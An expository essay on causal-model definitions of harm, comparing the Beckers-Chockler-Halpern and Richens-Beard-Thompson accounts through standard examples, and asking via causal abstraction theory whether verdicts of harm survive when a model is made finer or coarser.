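# Whether verdicts of harm survive when a causal model is made finer or coarser

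## How a causal model represents what happened and what would have happened

A causal model describes a situation formally, using variables with their possible values and equations for how some variables determine the values of others. Philosophers and computer scientists use these models to work out what caused what, and since 2022 some have also used them to define harm. Roughly, they say an event harms a person if it causes an outcome that is worse for that person than some alternative. A verdict of harm (whether an event harmed someone, and how much) is therefore relative to a model, and any real situation has many models, some more detailed than others.

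The choice of model can reverse a verdict of harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a case from the philosopher Bradley in which Batman drops dead of a heart attack and, a millisecond later, a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him had he still been alive. In a model with variables only for the heart attack, the cannonball and the death, Batman dies even without the heart attack, so the heart attack did not harm him. A larger model adds two variables, one for whether the heart attack killed him and one for whether the cannonball did. The cannonball did not in fact kill him, and if that fact is held fixed while the heart attack is removed, Batman lives. In the larger model, therefore, the heart attack did harm him.

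When does a verdict of harm survive a change in the model's detail, and which model should count when two give different verdicts? Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, raises the parallel question about causation, asking when verdicts are stable as variables are added to or removed from a model, and whether that stability is desirable. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, accept that two closely related models can give different verdicts about a cause and call this "a feature of our model, not a bug". In their view, it rightly shifts the argument to which model better represents the aspects of the world one cares about. They may well be right, but it would help to know which changes to a model can affect a verdict.

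### Variables, equations and contexts

A causal model M consists of a signature and a set of structural equations. The signature lists the variables and gives each variable's range, the set of values it can take. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. The rest are endogenous, and each endogenous variable X has its own equation, a function that gives a value of X for any values of the other variables.

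Halpern and Pearl illustrate this with a forest fire that lightning or an arsonist's match could start. The endogenous variables are L (lightning), ML (match lit) and F (fire), each equal to 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not. When the wood is dry and there is oxygen in the air, the equation for the fire is F = L ∨ ML, where ∨ means "or". The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, where the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and never the reverse. Lighting the match starts a fire, but starting a fire some other way does not light the match. Each equation represents a separate mechanism that an outside force could change without changing the others.

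The modeller has chosen to make the dryness of the wood exogenous here, treating it as a background condition. Only endogenous events can be causes under the definitions below, so nobody can use this model to conclude that dry wood caused the fire. A modeller who wants to consider that possibility has to give dryness its own equation.

A context, written u, assigns a value to every exogenous variable. The models in this literature are acyclic, meaning that the variables can be ordered so that each equation uses only earlier ones. Given a context, solving the equations in that order gives every variable exactly one value. Causal claims are therefore true or false relative to a pair (M, u) of a model and a context.

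Hitchcock gives two basic conditions for an adequate model. Its solution must match what actually happened, and the counterfactuals it implies must be true of the situation. These minimum requirements are sensible, but they do not settle the Batman case, because both the three-variable and the five-variable models meet them.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

To find out what would have happened if X had been x, we replace the equation for X with X = x and solve the model again. This replacement is called an intervention and is written X←x. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, defines the counterfactual value of Y in context u as the solution for Y in the altered model.

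Because the intervention replaces an equation, it affects only what is downstream. In Hitchcock's example, Suzy throws a rock, which flies, hits a window and breaks it. If we set "the rock hits" to 0, the window stays whole, but Suzy still threw the rock and it still flew. Someone who merely learned that no rock had hit the window might reasonably conclude that Suzy never threw one. Pearl illustrates this difference between intervening and learning with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". To evaluate the first, one keeps Kennedy's death as a known fact and adds the information that Oswald didn't kill him. To evaluate the second, one changes the model at Oswald's action and leaves open whether Kennedy dies.

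Often the context is only partly known. Pearl's general procedure then has three steps:

1. Abduction: use the evidence to narrow down the context.
2. Action: replace the equation of the variable in question with the hypothetical value.
3. Prediction: solve the altered model in the contexts that remain.

Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, applies the steps to a fire that needs both oxygen and a struck match. Given that there was no fire, would there have been one if someone had struck a match? There are four possible contexts, one for each combination of oxygen and match. The abduction step rules out the context with both, because there was no fire. The action step sets the match to "struck" in each of the remaining three. The prediction step then gives a fire in the context that had oxygen but no struck match, and no fire in the two without oxygen. If the context is fully known, the abduction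 step is unnecessary.

### But-for causes and actual causes

The simplest definition of causation is the but-for test, which courts use. X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and, for some other value x′, the outcome would not have occurred under X←x′. The test fails in cases of preemption, where one event causes an outcome that a backup would otherwise have caused. Halpern and Pearl cite a legal example in which two fires advance on a house. Fire A arrives first and burns it down, but fire B would have done so a little later. Many juries would call fire A the cause of the damage, even though the house would have burned without it.

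Halpern and Pearl's remedy was to apply the but-for test while holding some other variables fixed. Working out which variables, and at which values, took three versions. The earlier two let one set the other variables to values they did not actually have, which then required a further clause to keep out spurious causes. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, dropped that freedom: one may freeze other variables only at their actual values. This modified definition is the one that Beckers and colleagues build on, in a contrastive form that names the alternatives on both sides. As Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, state it for an outcome variable O, X = x rather than X = x′ is an actual cause of O = o rather than O = o′ in (M, u) if three conditions hold:

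- AC1. X = x and O = o are both true in (M, u).
- AC2. There is a set W of endogenous variables, with actual values w, such that under the intervention X←x′, W←w the outcome is O = o′, where o′ differs from o.
- AC3. X is minimal: no strict subset of X satisfies AC1 and AC2, whichever alternative values one tries for it.

AC1 requires only that the cause and the effect both happened. AC2, the central condition, is the but-for test when W is empty. Otherwise, it is a but-for test in which the variables in W are held at their actual values. AC3 is needed because X can stand for several variables at once. Halpern notes that without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

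The values x′ and o′ are the contrasts. They need not be stated when every variable has only two values, because there is then only one candidate for each. If a variable has more than two values, an action may be a cause in contrast with one alternative but not with another. X = x is a cause in Halpern's original sense exactly when it is a cause relative to some pair of contrasts.

The case for Halpern's definition rests on how it handles examples. He does not claim to have proved it right, and doubts that anyone could. He does prove that a single event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions, so the versions can differ only where that test fails.

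### Suzy and Billy

The standard example of preemption has Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. Both have perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. The detailed model has five endogenous variables: ST and BT for the two throws, SH and BH for whether Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS for whether the bottle shatters. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, gives the equations, in which ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

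SH = ST
BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
BS = SH ∨ BH

The second equation represents the asymmetry between the two children, since Billy's rock can hit an intact bottle only if Suzy's has not hit it. The table gives the solution for the actual context, in which both throw, and for the relevant interventions.

| | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST←0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
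| ST←0, BH←0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BT←0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suzy's throw fails the but-for test because without it, Billy's rock hits and the bottle shatters anyway. But Billy's rock did not actually hit, so AC2 allows W = {BH}, with BH held at 0. The bottle then survives if Suzy does not throw. AC1 holds, and AC3 holds automatically for a single variable, so ST = 1 rather than ST = 0 is an actual cause of BS = 1 rather than BS = 0.

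No comparable variable can be held fixed to make the shattering depend on Billy's throw. Setting BT to 0 does not affect Suzy's throw or her rock, and the bottle shatters as long as SH = 1. Holding more variables at their actual values only keeps the scenario closer to what actually happened, so AC2 fails for every choice of W.

Suzy's throw counts as a cause because of a peculiar state of affairs in which Billy throws with perfect aim and Suzy's rock is out of the way, yet Billy's rock does not hit. Halpern accepts that putting a variable into a model commits the modeller to the possibility of intervening on it, even against its own equation. Adding BH, the variable for whether Billy's rock hits, therefore both describes something that happened and adds a possible intervention on which the verdict about Suzy depends.

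### Parts of causes

Sometimes no single event passes the test but a combination does. In the forest fire example, where F = L ∨ ML, if the lightning struck and the arsonist also lit the match, removing either one alone would not prevent the fire, because the other would still burn the forest. Freezing variables at their actual values does not change this, because the other source of fire is then frozen in place. Only removing both prevents the fire, so under the modified definition the cause is the conjunction L = 1 ∧ ML = 1, and each conjunct is part of a cause. If the forest had needed both the lightning and the match to burn, each would have been a but-for cause by itself.

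Halpern thinks that what people call causes in ordinary speech often correspond to parts of causes, but the category is broad. In another of his examples, an assassin decides at the last moment not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote. The antidote is only part of a cause of the victim's survival, together with the assassin's restraint, because the victim would have died had there been poison and no antidote. Halpern finds this not unreasonable and grants that intuitions may differ.

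In the three-variable model, Batman's heart attack is part of a cause of his death, jointly with the cannonball, but is not itself a cause. The lightning has the same status. Billy's throw in the five-variable model is not even part of a cause. Any combination of changes that saves the bottle without intervening on the bottle itself must include ST or SH. Either of those passes AC2 alone when BH is held at 0, so AC3 removes BT from the combination.

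### Uncertainty about the context

Everything so far is deterministic once the context is given. To handle uncertainty, Beckers and colleagues keep the equations and add a probability distribution over contexts, so all the randomness comes from the exogenous variables. The probability of a causal claim is then the total probability of the contexts in which it is true. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use the same construction, with an independent noise variable for each endogenous variable. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) revisits an example of Pearl's in which one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water and another shoots a hole in the canteen. The traveller died of poison if he drank before the canteen was empty, and of thirst otherwise. The probability that the shooter caused the death is the probability,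 given the evidence, that the canteen was empty before he could drink. Conditioning on what happened can change an answer. Suppose two independent fair coins decide whether there is oxygen and whether someone strikes a match. Intervening to strike the match gives a fire with probability 1/2. Given that there is no fire, the three remaining contexts are equally likely, and the probability that striking the match would have produced one is 1/3. If the second coin always copies the first, the effect of intervening is still 1/2, but the counterfactual probability drops to 0, because there was no oxygen in any context without a fire. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that two models with the same graph can give the same results under interventions but different answers to counterfactual questions. No experiment could then tell them apart, even if they give different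 answers about whether a particular patient would have lived without the treatment.

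## How harm is defined on a causal model

To call a cause a harm, we need to know how well off the person is in each possible outcome, and which alternative to compare the actual outcome with. The usual answer in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred. Carlson argues against this account in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, but describes it as probably the most widely held. The account concerns harm overall, so a painful injection that prevents a fatal illness does not count as a harm.

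### Two objections to the counterfactual account

Bradley considers two objections very serious. One concerns preemption. The account implies, for example, that Batman's heart attack did not harm him. The other is that the account wrongly counts failing to benefit someone as harming them. In Bradley's example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker convinces Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account apparently implies that Batman harmed him, which Bradley finds implausible.

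Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, defends the account against both objections and three others. On failing to benefit, he discusses a similar case in which Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then keeps it. If Archie's intention was shaky, Jughead probably would not have got the hat anyway, so keeping it did not make him worse off. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, accepts this for some versions of the story but points out that Batman's intention may have been firm until the Joker intervened. In that version, Hanna thinks Batman does harm Robin slightly. The Joker harms Robin by depriving him of a benefit, and does so only by changing Batman's mind, so if that change of mind did not harm Robin, it is hard to see how the Joker did. Hanna suspects that people who resist this conclusion are judging Batman's conduct, which may be blameless, rather than its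 effect on Robin. But the argument assumes that the Joker harms Robin, and Klocksiem seems to doubt that losing so trivial a benefit is a genuine harm.

Others have abandoned the counterfactual account or tried to repair it. Bradley concluded that the notion of harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" that philosophers should replace. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* describes as probably false both the counterfactual account and its main rival, on which harming someone means causing them to be in a bad state. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, keeps the comparison but gives priority to the alternatives relevant to the question a situation raises. The two definitions on causal models are also repairs. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern replace the but-for test with actual causation and add a default utility. Richens, Beard and Thompson keep the counterfactual comparison but let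 the modeller choose the action to compare with.

### Harm with a default utility

Beckers and colleagues start from a causal utility model, which is a causal model with an endogenous outcome variable O, a utility function u that assigns a number u(o) to each outcome o, and a default utility d. O combines every part of the outcome into a single variable so that nobody can intervene on one part while holding another fixed. The utility function is typically that of the person who may have been harmed, but when a parent refuses a child ice cream, one might instead use the parent's view of what is good for the child.

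Take a model and a context in which X = x and O = o. Then X = x harms the person if there is an alternative value x′ for which two conditions hold:

- H1. u(o) < d.
- H2. For some outcome o′, X = x rather than X = x′ is an actual cause of O = o rather than O = o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

X = x strictly harms the person if, for the same x′, a third condition holds as well:

- H3. u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome under the intervention X←x′ with nothing else held fixed.

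H1 requires the person's utility to end up below the default. H2 requires the event to have caused this outcome rather than a better one. In the same notation, the counterfactual account requires only that u(o) < u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that would have followed from some alternative x′. It has no default and never holds other variables at their actual values. In the five-variable model of Batman's death, if the default is the utility of being alive, H1 and H2 both hold, so the heart attack harms him.

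The translation differs from what many philosophers have in mind because it allows any alternative value of X, not just the one that would most likely have occurred. Suppose the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. He would otherwise have sprayed both, but he could also have left Batman alone. Spraying one eye does no harm compared with what he would otherwise have done, but it counts as harm if we consider every alternative, because one of them leaves Batman unhurt. Carlson doubts that making harm contrastive rescues the counterfactual account, but a causal model at least makes the contrasts explicit, as the values in the range of X.

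H2 requires a better contrast because H1's comparison of the outcome with a default is not enough to identify harm. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a disease for which surgery can provide only temporary relief. A successful operation causes an outcome below the default of being alive and healthy, yet it would be odd to say that it harmed the patient. Under H2, the operation does not count as harm because the alternative to a successful operation is worse.

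H3 matters in cases where the event prevented something worse. A self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob, and leaving him with a utility of 0.5. Had the car done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car and injured him more severely, for a utility of 0. It did not in fact hit the stationary car, and if we hold that fixed while removing the swerve, Bob is unhurt and has utility 1. With a default of 1, the swerve harmed Bob. It did not strictly harm him, because without the swerve, and with nothing held fixed, he would have been worse off. Whenever an event harms someone without strictly harming them, the alternative would have strictly harmed them, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Such cases need at least three outcomes and a difference between actual and but-for causation. They are rare enough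 that the 2026 revision of *Quantifying Harm* sets H3 aside after stating it.

That revision also gives the amount of harm. If X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′, Beckers and colleagues define the harm relative to that contrast as

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)).

The harm that X = x causes is the largest such number over all contrasts x′ and o′, or 0 if X = x did not cause the outcome in contrast with anything. It is positive exactly when H1 and H2 hold. Because of the minimum, the harm is no greater than the outcome's shortfall from the default, even if some contrast would have been better than the default. It is also no greater than the outcome's shortfall from the best contrast, even if the default is better than that contrast.

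To cover benefits as well, the revision replaces the single default with an interval from d_h to d_b. Utilities below d_h are harms, those above d_b are benefits, and those in between are neither. If guests at a child's birthday party normally bring a gift worth $15 to $20, a $10 gift harms the child and a $30 gift benefits them, but a $17 gift does neither. The formula for harm uses d_h as the default.

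When the context is uncertain, the simplest extension is to average the harm over contexts. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable, with utility 0.5, while surgery either cures the patient, with utility 1, or, with a small probability p, causes death, with utility 0. Let the default be 1, and let the model contain only the choice and the outcome. Medication causes a harm of 0.5 in the contexts where surgery would have worked, so its expected harm is 0.5(1 − p). Surgery causes a harm of 0.5 in the contexts where it is fatal, so its expected harm is 0.5p. (Beckers and colleagues give 0.5 and p, which leaves out the contrast term in their own formula, but for p below one half surgery has the lower expected harm either way.) Now suppose the patient has long been used to the medication, and the default is 0.5. The medication then does no harm, while the expected harm of surgery is still 0.5p.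 Minimising harm now favours the medication, even though surgery has the higher expected utility.

### Harm with a default action

Richens and colleagues build their definition directly on the counterfactual account. An agent takes action a in circumstances x, which are facts the action cannot affect, and the outcome is y. The utility U(a, x, y) may depend on all three. The modeller also chooses a default action ā. This need not be doing nothing: for a drug it might be a placebo, and for medical negligence it might be standard clinical practice. The harm is

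h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y′ | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y′, and Y_ā is the outcome there would have been under the default action.

One calculates this with Pearl's three-step procedure, using the default action as the hypothetical one. If an outcome under the default action would have been better for the person, the difference in utility counts towards the harm, and otherwise it counts as zero. The harm is thus an expected shortfall relative to the default action. Benefit is the expected surplus, found by swapping the two utilities inside the maximum. To assess an action before taking it, one averages each over the action's possible outcomes.

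Expected harm and expected benefit have a simple relation to expected utility:

E[benefit | a, x] − E[harm | a, x] = E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x].

The proof uses the identity max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t, which holds for any number t. Let t be the utility of the actual outcome minus the utility of the outcome under the default action. Expected benefit minus expected harm is then the average of t over all pairs of actual and counterfactual outcomes, which equals the average utility of the actual outcome minus the average utility of the default outcome. If the action and the outcome have no hidden common cause, these averages are the expected utilities of the action taken and the default action.

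The theorem fixes the difference between expected benefit and expected harm but not the size of either. Suppose an action and the default each lead to a good outcome (utility 1) with probability 1/2 and a bad one (utility 0) otherwise. Their expected utilities are equal, so expected benefit must equal expected harm. If both actions turn out well in exactly the same contexts, expected harm and expected benefit are both 0. If one turns out well exactly when the other turns out badly, expected harm and expected benefit are both 1/2. An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between these two situations, so Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for harm.

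### Golf clubs and tips

In the golf clubs example, let Robin's utility be 1 if he gets the clubs and 0 if he does not. Batman keeps them, which is a but-for cause of Robin's not having them, so H2 holds. Whether H1 holds depends on the default utility. Beckers and colleagues set it at 0 because nothing in the story entitles Robin to expect golf clubs, so Batman does no harm. Now suppose Batman is a professional golfer, Robin has been his reliable caddy for years, and Batman has bought him a set at the start of every season. A default of 1 is then plausible, and Batman has harmed Robin. Richens and colleagues reach the same pair of verdicts by changing the default action. In their version, Alice does not give Bob clubs. If she has no obligation to, the default is not giving them, and she does no harm. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is handing them over, and the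 harm is 1.

The case of a customer who leaves no tip has exactly the same causal structure. Beckers and colleagues think that the customer harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. The equations and utilities can be identical in both places, so only the default can distinguish the two cases.

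Tips that vary in amount are a slightly harder test of the formulas. In *Quantifying Harm*, Alice's bill is $100, the waiter's utility is the tip in dollars divided by 100, and the customary 20% tip makes the default utility 0.2. The restaurant takes only cash tips, so Alice cannot tip more than she has in her wallet. Richens and colleagues do not discuss tipping, but their formula applies once we choose a default action.

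| What happened | Default utility | Harm (Beckers and colleagues) | Default action | Harm (Richens and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batman keeps the clubs; Robin has no claim to them | 0 | 0 | keep them | 0 |
| Batman keeps the clubs; Robin gets a set every season | 1 | 1 | give them | 1 |
| Alice has $5 and tips $5 | 0.2 | 0 | tip $5 | 0 |
| Alice has $5 and tips $1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | tip $5 | 0.04 |
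| Alice has $30 and tips $5 | 0.2 | 0.15 | tip $20 | 0.15 |

The default utility stays at 0.2 however much Alice has, because the formula already accounts for what she could have given. The default action does have to change, because she cannot tip $20 with $5 in her wallet. If a modeller kept the $20 default anyway, giving the waiter all her money would count as a harm of 0.15. Richens and colleagues allow the default to be a policy, so "tip 20%, or everything you have if that is less" would work in every row.

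The two columns of harms agree for a general reason. Suppose there is one action and one outcome in a known context, utility depends only on the outcome, and there are no other variables to hold fixed. Maximising over contrasts then gives the shortfall from the lower of d and the best available utility. Richens and colleagues' formula gives the shortfall from the utility of the default action's outcome. The two are equal if the default action's outcome has that lower utility. Given a default action, one can always make the definitions agree by setting d to the utility the action would have produced in that context. Given d, one cannot always find a default action to match, because there may be no available action that yields exactly d. In such simple cases the two teams differ mainly over how to specify the baseline. They disagree more seriously about holding variables fixed and about situations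 with several agents.

### What each team says against the other

Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues' basic definition uses but-for causation, which fails in cases of preemption. Richens and colleagues handle those cases with a further definition, path-specific harm, which counts only effects along chosen causal routes. Beckers and colleagues reply that choosing the routes gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result. Richens and colleagues respond that analysts routinely specify such routes when they measure treatment effects, and that different questions about harm require different routes.

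They also argue that causing a bad outcome is not enough for harm. In their example, an officer can try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and a second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The soldier would have died either way, but if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not shoot and have the officer attempt the rescue, neither sharpshooter fires and the soldier lives. So the officer's inaction was an actual cause of the death. The default must be higher than the utility of being dead, or else the second sharpshooter did not harm the soldier. If causing a bad outcome were enough for harm, the officer would therefore have harmed him too. Requiring strict harm does not avoid this verdict, because H3 rules out only alternatives that are worse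 than what happened, and attempting the rescue would have led to an equally bad outcome.

This verdict seems wrong, although Beckers and colleagues accept a similar one. In their example, someone must choose which of two children will live, and choosing the other child would have been no better. Yet if we hold fixed that the child originally chosen lives and switch the choice, both children survive, so the choice strictly harms the person who made it. They count this as a point in favour of their definition. The verdict on the officer also depends on the model. If we leave out the variable for the first sharpshooter and build his response into the equation for the soldier's death, the soldier dies whatever the officer does. Nothing is left to hold fixed that would save him, so on this model the officer did no harm.

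The choice between a default action and a default utility raises separate problems. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, the default action never does any harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a medication to a patient who turns out to have a very rare and severe allergy to it. They argue that the doctor clearly harmed the patient, but that the definition puts the harm at zero if the default action is to follow clinical guidelines and the doctor did so. They add that if the default is to leave patients untreated, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline and need not be the morally preferable action. To judge whether the medication harmed the patient, one compares it with no treatment, but if the question is whether a doctor did harm by neglecting a duty to treat, one compares the neglect with the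 treatment the guidelines require. This reply is fair, but it means the definition gives no answer until someone specifies which comparison to make.

A default utility has the opposite weakness, since it applies to everyone's actions at once. Suppose Alice keeps her golf clubs, and Eve then robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. For Eve to have harmed Bob, the default must be higher than his utility after the robbery. But Bob would have been better off if Alice had given him the clubs, so by the same default Alice harmed him too, even though she owed him nothing and knew nothing of Eve. With default actions, the modeller can give each agent a separate baseline, such as keeping the clubs for Alice and not robbing Bob for Eve. The example looks like the hardest counterexample to the default utility to answer, because it doesn't involve holding variables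 fixed in a suspicious way.

In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, Bob has $1, Alice steals some money from him by hacking his credit card, and a sympathetic colleague then gives him the same amount. Bob ends up with $1. If the default is also $1, H1 fails and the theft did not harm him. To count the theft in full, the default would have to be $1 plus whatever Alice stole, which is hard to justify. Richens and colleagues' basic definition also gives zero harm, because the colleague would have given Bob nothing without the theft. They get a positive amount of harm only by using path-specific harm.

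Richens and colleagues also object to taking the maximum over contrasts, which in effect measures every action against the best one available in that context. If some patients would have done better on a second drug, people usually say that the first drug was less effective for them, not that it harmed them. Beckers and colleagues see comparing all the options as an advantage, because comparing a drug only with no treatment ignores any effective alternative that was available.

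Checking for harm under Beckers and colleagues' definition means searching through alternative actions and sets of variables to hold fixed. They show that this search is intractable in the worst case, likely taking time exponential in the number of variables. Richens and colleagues see this as a serious limitation, since even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions and outcomes. The 2026 revision replies that many cases of interest have few variables with few values, that symmetries should often simplify larger cases, and that the search is manageable wherever but-for causation suffices. This may be true of legal disputes and philosophers' examples, but it does not cover a continuous dose.

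### What a verdict depends on

Five ingredients of a model can affect the verdict under one or both definitions. Making the model more detailed can change any of them.

- Which variables exist. Actual causation depends on what one can hold fixed, as with the first sharpshooter's shot. The basic definition of Richens and colleagues holds nothing fixed, so an added variable matters to it only if it changes what would have happened under the default action or how likely that was.
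- Which values the variables can take. The range of the action supplies the contrasts, and the range of the outcome determines which differences the utility can register. If Bob's car could also have alerted him, and he would have avoided the collision unhurt, then steering into the fence strictly harmed him.
- The contrast or default. A default utility may need revising once a new outcome appears in the model. A default action such as "no treatment" may turn out to cover several different actions, each with its own consequences.
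- The utility function. If a detailed model divides one outcome into several, each needs its own utility, and these may lie on different sides of the default.
- The distribution of chance. Expected harm depends on how probable each context is, and on whether the contexts in which an action turns out badly are the same ones in which the alternative would have turned out well.

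## What makes a coarse causal model faithful to a detailed one

Two models may give different verdicts of harm because one of them is wrong about what would have happened. The difference is due to the level of detail only if both models are correct and one leaves things out. The theory of causal abstraction gives conditions under which a coarse model correctly summarises the causal relations in a fine one. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) sets out a series of increasingly strict conditions, starting from a looser definition by Rubenstein and colleagues (2017).

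### Two routes to the same coarse state

In one of their examples, 99 people vote for or against a proposition, and the campaign for it can run either, both or neither of two ads. The fine model has variables A1 and A2 for whether each ad runs, X1 to X99 for the votes, and T for the number of votes in favour. The exogenous variables determine which ads run and how each person would vote under any combination of ads. The coarse model keeps A1 and A2 but sorts the voters into three groups of 33, such as older wealthy voters and young singles. It has variables G1, G2 and G3 for the number of votes in favour in each group, and T′, which is 1 if the proposition passes and 0 if it fails.

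The abstraction map τ sends each state of the fine model to a state of the coarse model. A state is any assignment of values to the endogenous variables, including assignments that only an intervention could produce. Here τ keeps A1 and A2 unchanged, adds up the votes in each group, and replaces T with 1 if T is at least 50 and with 0 otherwise.

A second map, ω, sends interventions on the fine model to interventions on the coarse model. Running the first ad is the same intervention in both. Setting all 33 votes in the first group, with 20 in favour, corresponds to G1←20. Setting only the third voter's vote to "for" has no coarse counterpart. The other 32 votes could still bring the group's total to anything from 1 to 33, and no coarse intervention sets a total to "at least 1".

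With both maps in place, there are two ways to work out the coarse result of a fine intervention. Suppose that in some context no ads run, 15 people in each group vote in favour, and the proposition fails with 45 votes. Suppose also that the first ad would have won over ten more people in the first group. One can intervene in the fine model, find 55 votes in favour, and then apply τ, which gives G1 = 25, G2 = 15, G3 = 15 and T′ = 1. Or one can move to the coarse model first and set A1 to 1 there. The coarse model is faithful if both routes always lead to the same state. For a fine context u and a fine intervention i, the requirement is

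τ(M_fine(u, i)) = M_coarse(τ_U(u), ω(i)),

where M(u, i) is the state that a model reaches in context u after intervention i, and τ_U sends each fine context to a coarse one.

The election models meet this requirement because the result depends only on how many people vote in favour. If one person in the first group had two votes instead, 49 people in favour would produce 50 votes only if that person was among them. The number of people in favour in each group would then no longer determine whether the proposition reached 50 votes, so no equation for T′ in terms of G1, G2 and G3 would be correct. People in the same group can still respond differently to the ads. The coarse equations depend only on how many people in each group would vote in favour under each combination of ads, and the coarse context can record those numbers.

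### Exact and uniform transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues define exact transformation for models with a probability distribution over contexts. The modeller chooses which interventions to allow in each model, a map τ from fine states to coarse states, and a map ω from allowed fine interventions to allowed coarse ones. Every allowed coarse intervention must be the counterpart of at least one allowed fine intervention, and if one fine intervention includes another, its counterpart must include the other's counterpart. The main condition is that, for each allowed fine intervention, applying τ to the fine model's resulting distribution over states gives the coarse model's distribution under the corresponding intervention.

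Beckers and Halpern object that this condition is far too easy to satisfy, because it places no constraint on what happens in contexts of probability zero or under interventions that the modeller has not allowed. Any two unrelated models can therefore be made exact transformations of each other. For example, the election model and the model of two children throwing rocks at a bottle might each give one context probability 1 and allow no intervention except doing nothing. If τ maps every state of the election model to the one state that occurs in the rock-throwing model, the condition holds. A similar map makes it hold in the other direction.

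Two models can also be exact transformations of each other and still differ in harm. In one model of a treatment, a fair coin determines whether the patient recovers, treated or not. In another, the coin determines whether the patient would recover only with the treatment or only without it. If the choice to treat is independent of the coin, each model is an exact transformation of the other, with τ and ω as identity maps. But these are the two cases from earlier, and with no treatment as the default, Richens and colleagues' expected harm is 0 in the first and 1/2 in the second.

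Beckers and Halpern define a uniform transformation to deal with their own counterexample. For every distribution over fine contexts, some distribution over coarse contexts must make the coarse model an exact transformation of the fine one. They prove that this is equivalent to having a single context map τ_U for which the equation above holds in every context and for every allowed intervention. The coin example also fails this condition, because the first model has a context in which the patient recovers with or without the treatment, and no context in the second model matches it. Matching probabilities is not enough, since verdicts about causes and harms are relative to a context.

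### Deriving ω from τ

The modeller can still choose ω in a uniform transformation, and a strange choice can hide a causal difference between the models. Imagine two lamps. In one model, the second lamp copies the first, and the only allowed interventions set the first lamp. In the other model, the lamps are independent, and the only allowed interventions set both lamps to the same value. Let τ map each state to itself, and let ω pair "turn the first lamp on" with "turn both lamps on", and likewise for off. The two models are then in the same state after each pair of interventions. Each is therefore a uniform transformation of the other, although the first lamp affects the second in only one of them.

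In another of Beckers and Halpern's counterexamples, the supposedly coarse model is the more detailed one, because it contains an extra switch. It works like the fine model when the switch is on, but its equations can be anything when the switch is off. If τ maps every state of the fine model to one with the switch on, the models pass the test, even though the "coarse" model includes possibilities that the fine model doesn't represent.

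Beckers and Halpern respond with two changes. First, they require τ to be surjective, so every coarse state must come from at least one fine state. This requirement excludes the extra switch. Second, they compute ω from τ. They find the counterpart of a fine intervention X←x by applying τ to every fine state in which X = x. If the resulting set contains exactly the coarse states in which some coarse variables Y have the values y, the counterpart is Y←y. Otherwise, the intervention has no counterpart. The table applies this procedure to the election.

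| Fine intervention | Coarse states that τ produces | Coarse counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Run the first ad | all those with A1 = 1 | A1←1 |
| Fix all 33 votes in the first group, 20 in favour | all those with G1 = 20 | G1←20 |
| Fix the total T at 55 | all those with T′ = 1 | T′←1 |
| Fix the third voter's vote in favour | all those with G1 of at least 1 | none |
| Do nothing | all of them | do nothing |

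A coarse model is a τ-abstraction of the fine model if it meets the consistency requirement under this ω and the context map is surjective. The two lamp models no longer meet this definition. Since τ changes nothing, ω must map "turn the first lamp on" to itself, and the two models give different results for the second lamp after that intervention.

### Strong and constructive abstraction

In a τ-abstraction, the modeller still chooses which fine interventions to allow. A strong abstraction removes this choice. It applies the consistency requirement to every fine intervention that has a coarse counterpart, and it requires every possible coarse intervention to be the counterpart of some fine one.

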